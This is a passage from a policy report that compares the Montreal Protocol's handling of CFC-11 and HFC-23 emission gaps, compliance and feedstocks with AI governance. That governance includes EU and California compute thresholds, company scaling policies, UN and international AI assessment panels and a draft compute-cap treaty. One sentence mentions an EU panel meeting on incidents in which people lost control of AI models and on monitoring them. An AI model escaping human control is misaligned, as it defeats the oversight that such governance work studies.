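| 2021 | Eastern China | 2014–2017 and 2019 | Down 10 ± 3, to 5 ± 1 |

Global emissions were back to about their 2008–2012 level. The 2018 paper and the inspections that followed probably helped. But emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, had dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. Some of the illegal CFC-11 is also still inside buildings. According to the global study, the stock in foam and equipment had grown by an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, and it will leak out slowly.

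The adjustment procedure was of no use to the parties here, because the limit on CFC-11 was already zero. They needed to find out who was exceeding it, and they could do so only because two research stations happened to be in the right place.

### HFC-23

IISD describes HFC-23 as the longest-lived and most potent greenhouse gas among the HFCs. The treaty gives it a global warming potential of 14,800. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy, "to the extent practicable", the HFC-23 that their HCFC and HFC factories generate. This obligation began in 2020, or when a country ratified if that was later. By the end of 2023 it covered every country that reported making HCFC-22.

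From 1995 to 2014, emissions calculated from air measurements differed from those expected from reports by an average of 700 tonnes a year. Over the next four or five years, the gap grew to about 15,000 tonnes a year. Expected emissions fell because a few developing countries reported destroying much more of the gas or using it as a raw material. But measured emissions rose to a record of about 16,900 tonnes a year in 2018–2019, and had fallen by only 16 per cent by 2023.

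TEAP's total for all known sources, including semiconductor plants, fire protection and very cold refrigeration, is 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year. Laboratory work published in 2025 showed that chemical reactions in the atmosphere add at most another 215 tonnes. That leaves 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes unexplained in 2023, which would warm the climate as much as 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

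Either factories have destroyed less of the gas than their governments reported, or there is a large source that nobody has counted, or both. Measured emissions equal 1.1 per cent of the HCFC-22 produced. The figure would be about 2 per cent if factories had destroyed none of the gas, so they seem to have destroyed some, but the reported figures imply only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Governments reported that about 23,000 tonnes was destroyed or used as a raw material in 2023. That is roughly twice the unexplained amount, so overstated destruction could explain the whole gap, but the measurements are not enough to tell whether it does.

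The gap may also be linked to the loss of funding for destroying HFC-23. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme of the UN climate treaty, rich countries bought credits that paid for emission cuts in poorer ones. In 2010 and 2011 the scheme paid for the destruction of nearly 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, mostly in China, and inspectors verified the results. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), TEAP told delegates in November 2025 that the market for these credits had ended in 2015, just when the gap opened, but that any link would be speculative. The suspicion is reasonable because destroying the gas costs money, but nobody has shown that any plant stopped destroying it.

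Measurements at Gosan put eastern China's emissions at 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while the government reported 900 for the whole country. That difference makes up about 40 per cent of the global gap. Eastern China's estimated emissions were 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and their decline accounts for most of the fall in world emissions since then. Emissions from South Korea, western Japan and north-western Europe also exceeded what their governments reported, but by much less. North-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes, while its governments reported 20.

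The regional estimates add up to 6,100 tonnes, or 43 per cent of the world total. It is unclear where the other 8,100 tonnes came from. No recent estimates exist for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, but they reported generating only about 7 per cent of the world's HFC-23, or roughly 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, more than 6,000 tonnes would remain unexplained. Much of that could come from the parts of China that Gosan does not cover. It could also come from factories that generate more than they report, or from a process no one has identified.

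An Environmental Investigation Agency report, quoted by the trade news site Cooling Post, blames industry confidentiality and under-reporting for "a significant lack of data". TEAP made a similar but milder point in 2025, telling delegates that more information from individual plants would be very helpful.

### What the parties did about the gap

The parties asked the panels for reports on HFC-23 in 2023 and again in 2024. When Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland proposed a third request in November 2025, some delegates asked what repeating it would achieve. They had a point, since the 2025 reports reached the same main conclusions as those of 2024. The sponsors and their supporters answered that the gap was far larger than the uncertainty in either panel's method, so it could not be measurement error. The two positions are compatible, because the gap is real but another calculation from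 the same stations and the same voluntary data was unlikely to explain it.

One delegation wanted the panels to give more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Other delegations strongly opposed naming a region, and the final text leaves the region out. Scientists had already named eastern China in journals, as they had with CFC-11, but a consensus decision needs China's agreement. The parties also dropped a request for the Multilateral Fund to pay for cutting HFC-23 emissions.

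In *Decision XXXVII/2*, the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol asked for the third update and otherwise relied on invitations. It invited countries that make HCFC-22 to explain, by 28 February 2026, how they estimated their emissions. It also invited them to report how much HFC-23 they had generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025, and to encourage research on their own sources.

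The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) came out in September, but the discrepancy remained when the parties met in Kigali that November. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged governments to share emission estimates based on atmospheric observations, again voluntarily, and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. This is a small step forward, since it invites governments to share atmospheric measurements as well as their own accounts.

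New stations would help more. An advisory committee has identified ten locations for them, and in 2025 the parties allowed the Secretariat to spend $100,000 on preparing sites. In Kigali they discussed who would run the stations, pay for them, own the data and bear liability. They could not agree on arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. A government may hesitate to host a station whose measurements could show that it, or its neighbour, has broken the rules.

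### The non-compliance procedure

At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties adopted a procedure for dealing with members that miss their limits. A case can start when one party raises doubts about another, when the Secretariat notices a problem in the data, or when a country reports that it has failed to comply despite its best efforts. The Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties elected from different regions, then examines the case and looks for an amicable solution. It can only make recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides.

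The parties also agreed on an indicative list of possible responses, in three steps:

1. help, such as money, training, technology or advice on collecting data;
2. a formal caution;
3. suspension of specific rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in controlled substances.

A country usually submits a plan with dated targets, and the committee checks its progress every year. The argument for starting with help is that most failures come from weak customs services or a lack of money, which a penalty would make worse. Countries may also report their own failures more readily if they expect assistance.

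In November 2025, the parties closed Libya's case because it was back within its HCFC limits. They asked Tajikistan and Zambia for explanations or plans and cautioned them about further measures. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had offered to return to its HFC limits by 2035, and the parties asked for a revised plan. Four countries, including Iceland, had not reported their 2024 data, which is itself a breach.

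At that meeting the parties also used the third step for the first time, 33 years after creating it. North Korea had repeatedly exceeded the limits on HCFC production and consumption it had committed to, and the parties suspended its trade in HCFCs with all other members. The ban lasts until the country returns to compliance or the parties decide otherwise. It resembles the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, but it applies to a member and covers only one group of chemicals.

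The suspension shows that the parties are willing to go beyond cautions, but it may not show much more. North Korea makes its own HCFCs, so a trade ban cannot stop it from producing them for use at home. It is also politically isolated, and few companies elsewhere will notice its absence from the market. The parties have never had to decide whether to cut off a large exporter that other members depend on.

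The procedure has not been much use against the HFC-23 gap either. The 2025 cases all concerned a named country's figures, plans or missing reports, but HFC-23 measurements cover only part of the main suspect's territory, and more than half of the emissions come from places without an estimate. The duty is also loose, because a government can argue about what was "practicable" more easily than about a limit of zero.

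The July 2026 deadlock over the committee's seats began at the November 2025 meeting. The Eastern European group of countries had failed to agree on a candidate, and Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that only regional groups could nominate, and delegates argued until after midnight.

### Chemicals used as raw materials

In London the parties exempted feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. NRDC explains that the exemption is based on the assumption that nearly all of the chemical is consumed and hardly any escapes.

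That assumption has become less safe as the exempt uses have grown. Developing countries have halved their HCFC-22 production for controlled uses since 2012 but sharply increased production for feedstock use, mostly to make fluorinated plastics and other fluorine compounds. Total world production of HCFC-22 therefore rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2023. Every tonne produced generates HFC-23, whether or not the HCFC-22 counts towards a limit.

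TEAP has found that emissions from feedstocks are higher than it previously thought. In 2025 some parties proposed a decision that would only have asked governments for more information. Others objected to the burden, or argued that the Montreal Protocol exempts feedstocks and that the climate treaty covers some of the emissions. The proposal singled out halon 1301, which factories use to make the insecticide fipronil. The proposal's supporters offered to replace this with a general reference to processes where TEAP had calculated exceptionally high emissions, but the group could not agree on that either, and the talks ended without a decision.

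### Very short-lived substances

Some chlorine compounds break down in the air within about six months. The best known is dichloromethane, a solvent and paint stripper that is also a raw material for HFC-32. The negotiators left such gases out of the Protocol because most of what is emitted never reaches the stratosphere. Some does, especially when factories release it where strong updraughts lift it quickly, as in parts of Asia.

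Short-lived gases are hard to fit into the treaty, which gives each chemical one ozone-depleting potential. The damage from a gas that lasts a few months depends on where and in which season it escapes, so a single value would be too high for some countries and too low for others. The parties asked the panels for information on these substances in 2023, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2024 TEAP Progress Report* (2024) covered them. Later in 2024 the parties asked for an update on the most widely used ones. They have not set any limits, which would require an amendment.

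### Nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide breaks down in the stratosphere into compounds that destroy ozone. A kilogram does about 1.7 per cent as much damage as a kilogram of CFC-11, but people release roughly 11 million tonnes a year, mainly by spreading fertiliser and manure. That does as much damage as about 190,000 tonnes of CFC-11, more than three times the amount emitted in 2019. Ravishankara, Daniel and Portmann calculated in *Science* in 2009 that nitrous oxide was then the most important ozone-depleting emission and would remain so through the century.

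Lesotho defended its July 2026 request for more information by arguing that nitrous oxide was the last ozone-depleting substance the protocol did not control. The protocol also does not control very short-lived gases, but nitrous oxide is by far the largest of the uncontrolled substances. When Lesotho withdrew the request, it said it might return to the subject, according to IISD. In November, civil society groups in Kigali also listed nitrous oxide among the emerging threats to the ozone layer (KBC).

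The treaty's methods fit nitrous oxide poorly. Factory and customs records cannot be used to measure farm emissions, because soil bacteria make most of the gas that farming releases, and the amount depends on the weather, the soil and when the fertiliser is applied. A limit would have to apply to fertiliser or to farming methods. The parties would be asking far more farmers to change than they did with methyl bromide, and could not offer them a substitute, because farmers do not use nitrous oxide on purpose in the field. Opponents could also object, as they did with HFCs, that the climate treaty already covers the gas.

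## AI laws and company policies that provide for their own revision

Some AI rules already include a procedure for changing them as the technology changes. The European Commission can change a key figure in the EU's AI Act by delegated act, a measure that alters details of an EU law under powers granted by that law. In California, a state department must recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. AI companies write and revise their own safety policies.

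### Measuring models by computation

The AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk". They must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

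A compute threshold selects AI models for scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called training compute the most suitable measure then available for this purpose, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. A company can calculate it while planning the training, before there is a model to test. The measure also spares small firms, which cannot afford training on this scale.

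Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre with the same main title, give a simple formula for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

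A regulator can check the answer by using the hardware. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Estimates by the two methods usually differ by less than a factor of two, which is accurate enough because the computation used to train leading models has been growing four- or fivefold a year.

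### How the EU can change the threshold

Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*). This is a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The article includes no review date and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, no formula for adjusting the figure automatically.

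Article 97, reproduced in *Chapter XI* on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts a delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Neither can amend the act, but an objection from either one blocks it. Under the EU's treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new figure binds companies directly. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force stay valid.

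A new threshold could therefore apply three to six months after the Commission adopts it, while an ozone adjustment takes about 14 months from formal proposal to binding limit. Both powers cover only what lawmakers have already agreed to regulate. The ozone parties adopt adjustments themselves, based on an expert assessment. In the EU, the Commission can decide without waiting for a scientific report, and governments can only block its decision.

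Delegated acts may save less time than this suggests, because ordinary legislation can also move quickly. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) went through the ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the law was in force by 27 July, about eight months after the proposal. It simplified companies' duties and banned AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images, but did not change the 10²⁵ figure. Governments wanted these changes, and as with the HFC amendment, agreement seems to matter more than the number of formal steps.

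### Arguments for raising and lowering it

The main argument for a higher threshold is that the present one will soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models would exceed different thresholds. It assumes that the computation available for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go into training models for release, and that companies will keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

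| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| One-tenth of the largest training run so far | Not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

These numbers don't forecast the regulator's workload, because some of the models will never be sold in Europe and the database behind the forecast leaves out many less prominent ones. Erben and colleagues' own projections for 10²⁵ FLOP, covering August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. In all the forecasts, a fixed threshold takes in more new models every year.

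The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (AFP, in The New Indian Express, October 2026). If it did not grow, it would have fewer than one person per model by the end of 2028 on the median forecast, and it has other work to do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with limited resources needs a clear cutoff to decide where to focus. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They calculated that even over six months, a threshold would have to allow for a doubling of training compute.

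However, better algorithms let companies get the same ability from less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a later model trained with a tenth of that might be able to do the same. A higher threshold would not cover the later model.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. If regulators want to see new abilities early, it should rise with the largest models. Linking it to the largest training run would raise it automatically, although the regulator would need reliable figures for that run. If regulators want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold should fall over time, which would bring more and more companies under the rules. Erben and colleagues favoured the first aim, and suggested that regulators use other tools as abilities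 spread to smaller models. The ozone parties never had to make this choice when they cut CFCs, because a tonne did as much damage in 1996 as in 1987 and there was no reason to permit more.

The Act partly addresses the problem of capable small models. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size and number of users. This takes a separate decision for each model, but it lets the Commission act even if the threshold is set too high.

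Changing the threshold would not help if training compute stopped being a good guide to a model's ability. Some recent models do much better when they use more computation for inference, the process of producing an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold counts training and none imposes duties based on inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a leading model while staying under a training threshold: further training of a smaller model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more inference. The Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks by delegated act, but a rule that counted inference would change what the law measures and would probably need new legislation. The parties to the Montreal Protocol would face the same obstacle if they wanted to limit HFOs because of their persistence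 in water.

### Pressure for a change, and no change yet

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the threshold already looked outdated by July 2025, and that the Commission planned to brief governments in September on updating it. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision and wanted companies to have a way to rebut the presumption. In October the European Commission (2025) presented the study by Erben and colleagues as one of six that would inform how it applied the Act.

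In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Commission's power to enforce the rules for these models began in August, and in late November the text of Article 51 on its website still gave the threshold as 10²⁵. Because of the objection period, a change adopted in December 2026 would normally not apply before March 2027.

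The procedure is quick, so it probably doesn't explain the delay. The Commission had a specific recommendation, support from governments and the legal power to act. It may have been reluctant to exempt models while public concern about AI was growing, or to change a rule that companies were just learning to follow. Unlike Article 51, the Montreal Protocol sets a date by which its parties must look at the evidence again.

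### The EU's scientific panel

The Act also set up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office on how to classify and test models. Members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. At least 80 per cent must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries, and no country may have more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members may not have conflicts of interest with AI companies. TEAP has members from industry, so it knows more about what goes on inside companies but has more trouble showing that it is neutral.

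Because the EU panel lacks those insiders, it has to ask for information. One-third of its members can authorise a request for the Commission to demand documents from a company, but the AI Office may refuse. The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", which needs a simple majority. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then demand information, test the model, order measures or classify it as a systemic-risk model, but it does not have to do any of these.

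An alert lets experts raise a problem with a single product at any time, which would have been useful to the ozone panels when they found unexplained emissions. But an alert does not start a revision of the threshold, and the Commission can change the threshold without the expert panel's opinion.

The panel started late. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the Commission planned in summer 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts during the first year of the new duties, before enforcement powers began. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that help improve AI. The Commission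 mentions no alert or formal opinion in its account of the panel, updated on 5 November.

### California's yearly recommendations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the count includes computation a company uses to modify the model later. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it.

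By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating, and report its recommendations to the legislature. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

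The California Department of Technology cannot change the definitions in SB 53 itself. If its first report recommends a new threshold, the legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the report. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs two-thirds of each house. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, mainly for other reasons.

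SB 53 thus has the regular review that the EU's threshold lacks, but it has no quick way to act on the results, as the EU does. In the Montreal Protocol's terms, California has a yearly assessment but needs an amendment for each change. The legislature may still find a yearly report from its own administration useful, because the public will be able to see when lawmakers ignore a recommendation. However, the department reviews only who is covered by the law, not whether the duties are strict enough.

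### Companies that revise their own limits

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Several AI companies instead use capability thresholds, promising stricter safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One of its later thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make biological or chemical weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse.

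Such thresholds are more closely tied to the danger than a count of operations is, but they are harder to apply. The company can test a model only once it exists, and the results may be unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had.

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Nobody outside the company had to agree, so changes could be very quick. About a week before applying the new safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model against some employees with privileged access. Ryan Greenblatt,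 a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before having to meet it.

In the original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. The company now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it publishes regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals. It would consider a delay mainly if it were ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

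Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests could not show clearly enough when a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could meet the highest security standards without help from governments, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

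Chris Painter, of the AI testing organisation METR, told the magazine that he understood the change but saw it as further evidence that society was unprepared. He feared that without clear thresholds that could force a halt, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that raised the alarm. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth most when pausing is expensive. Still, Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious. The ozone parties faced the same problem and responded by restricting trade with states outside the treaty, which no single company can do to its rivals.

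OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has changed in similar ways. The April 2025 version had two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needed safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to such harm, and needed safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group assessed the models and made recommendations to the company's leadership, which made the decisions.

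The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks because OpenAI thought its rules on use and model behaviour were a better way to handle it. It also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce that it was relaxing the requirements, and check that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new version also reduced the testing of modified models and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

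SB 53 now makes changes like that harder to hide. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still decides what the framework requires, so it can avoid a violation by rewriting a promise before it has to keep it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a chemical producer that wanted a looser limit had to persuade its government, which then had to persuade the other parties.

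## International assessment of AI and draft treaties with adjustable limits

European and Californian rules apply only to companies that do business there, and a company's safety policy applies only to that company. No treaty limits how capable an AI model may be, or how much computation a company may use to train one. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its members to general principles and contains no numerical limits. Governments have gone further on assessment, and two international bodies of experts now report on AI. Treaties with adjustable limits exist only as drafts by researchers and campaigners.

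### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It must publish a summary report every year and may add briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can tell governments what the evidence shows but not what to do about it. The resolution restricts the panel to non-military AI.

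The 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Some work in industry, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

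The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The UN supplies the secretariat, but the staff who help draft the reports answer to the panel for the content. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, pay for the work.

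The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. US opposition matters because, by the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.

### The first report and its reception

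The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, four months after the panel first met. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. It also cited a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

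The panel described an "evidence dilemma". Governments want solid evidence before they commit to costly measures, but if they wait for it they may lose the chance to prevent the harm. The ozone negotiators faced a similar problem in 1987, when they agreed on limits before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

Companies hold much of the evidence that governments lack. The panel found that AI companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own risk thresholds, which nobody outside verifies. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies test. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

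The panel could not say with confidence how far AI makes it easier for private groups to cause a pandemic, or whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth in the whole economy. The members endorsed the report as a broad consensus and did not have to agree with every point. They mostly avoided recommendations, but called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. This advice is mild, but it favours the UN, the panel's parent organisation.

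At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was less restrained, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those whose countries do not develop AI, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

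The report gave governments a scientific starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is for discussion and cannot set binding limits. A fuller report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the United Nations has promised thematic briefs in between. One planned subject is how well existing AI rules work, which is the closest the panel has come to the feasibility studies that TEAP writes for the ozone parties.

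### The International AI Safety Report

The other assessment, which Bengio also chairs, began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to the UK government, an interim version followed in May 2024, and the first full edition was ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. The second edition appeared in February 2026.

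The International AI Safety Report covers less ground than the UN panel's report. It focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and covers what these models can do, what harm they might cause and how developers try to prevent it. A year between editions proved too long, so the team also publishes short "key updates". The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities, and the second, in November, covered safeguards.

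Britain provides the report's secretariat, and governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Companies and civil society groups comment too, but the chair and writers decide what to change. The British government says neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition. The United States supported that edition but not the 2026 one. No treaty or UN resolution requires the report to continue, so it depends on countries being willing to host it and take part.

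The two assessments agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. Bengio worked on both, and the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for its account of the evidence dilemma and for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

### How they compare with the ozone panels

| | Ozone panels | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the work | The parties to the treaty, often with specific questions | The General Assembly, in general terms | The countries that met at Bletchley, in general terms |
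| How often | Full assessments at least every four years, with reports in between | Yearly, with briefs in between | Roughly yearly, with updates in between |
| Information from companies | Industry experts sit on TEAP and its committees | Some members work in industry, and developers choose what data to share | Published research and companies' comments on drafts |
| Who must use the findings | The parties, who must review their limits and base any adjustment on an assessment | Nobody | Nobody |

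The AI assessments come out more often than the ozone panels' full ones, so a lack of up-to-date reports is not the main problem. The ozone parties had a schedule of cuts, and their panels could work out the effects of changing it. Governments have no limit on AI training to change, so they have not asked either AI body to compare two possible limits.

Neither the UN panel nor the EU's scientific panel can force a company to hand over information, though the EU panel can ask the European Commission to do so. TEAP cannot force companies either, but its members know from their own work what a factory can do, and scientists can check reported emissions against measurements of the air. A few members of the UN panel have comparable inside knowledge of AI companies, but they serve as individuals, and the panel has no right to their employers' test results.

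### Independence from governments or influence over them

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argued that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists can write credible ones only if they are free from political influence. A body that balances the two can lead countries to act together, but it loses its authority if it fails to.

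One argument for putting independence first is that governments may remove details when they have to approve the wording. In November 2025, for example, the ozone parties could agree on a request about HFC-23 only by leaving out eastern China. A similar process for AI could remove the names of companies or countries, and it would be slow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line, takes five years or more to complete a full assessment, while the UN's AI panel wrote its first report in about three months.

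The opposite worry is that governments can easily ignore a report they had no part in. If they set the question, they have a reason to deal with the answer. Donors did not accept TEAP's estimate for the Multilateral Fund in 2026, but they spent months arguing about how it was calculated. Independence also has not protected either AI assessment from a government that objects to it. The United States opposed the UN panel before it had published anything, so it cannot have been objecting to the panel's findings.

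In the ozone system, governments nominate the experts and choose the questions but do not edit the findings, which suggests that they can take part in an assessment without controlling its results. The UN panel already has part of this arrangement, since governments appointed its members and it has said it is ready to take on new tasks from them. Governments could now ask it how many models a given training limit would cover, or how soon better algorithms would make the limit useless. The answers would be more useful if a treaty required someone to act on them.

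### Miotti and Wasil's compute cap

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with two thresholds. Article II bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and requires governments to regulate those above 10²¹. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so lowering the threshold would outlaw systems that people already had. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, owners could keep their refrigerators when the parties cut CFC production.

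Three articles cover changes to these thresholds. Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva a year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the threshold for the ban. Under Article X, the yearly conference will discuss possible changes to both thresholds. Article VI gives an international agency the power to adjust them, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency.

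None of these articles sets the majority needed to change a threshold, or specifies whether a new number would bind a state that disagreed. Until the agency exists, a change would probably need an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that accept it. Once the agency exists, it could change the numbers itself, but the articles do not specify who inside it would decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaties Miotti and Wasil used as a model, has a clearer rule. A change to its lists of chemicals passes if its executive council recommends it and no member objects within the next 90 days. If a member objects, the members' conference decides. Once approved, the change binds every member.

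Under the proposal, the thresholds were expected to fall as algorithms improved. The limit could be lifted only if the agency had "compelling evidence" that it could build and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

### A treaty that depends on audits

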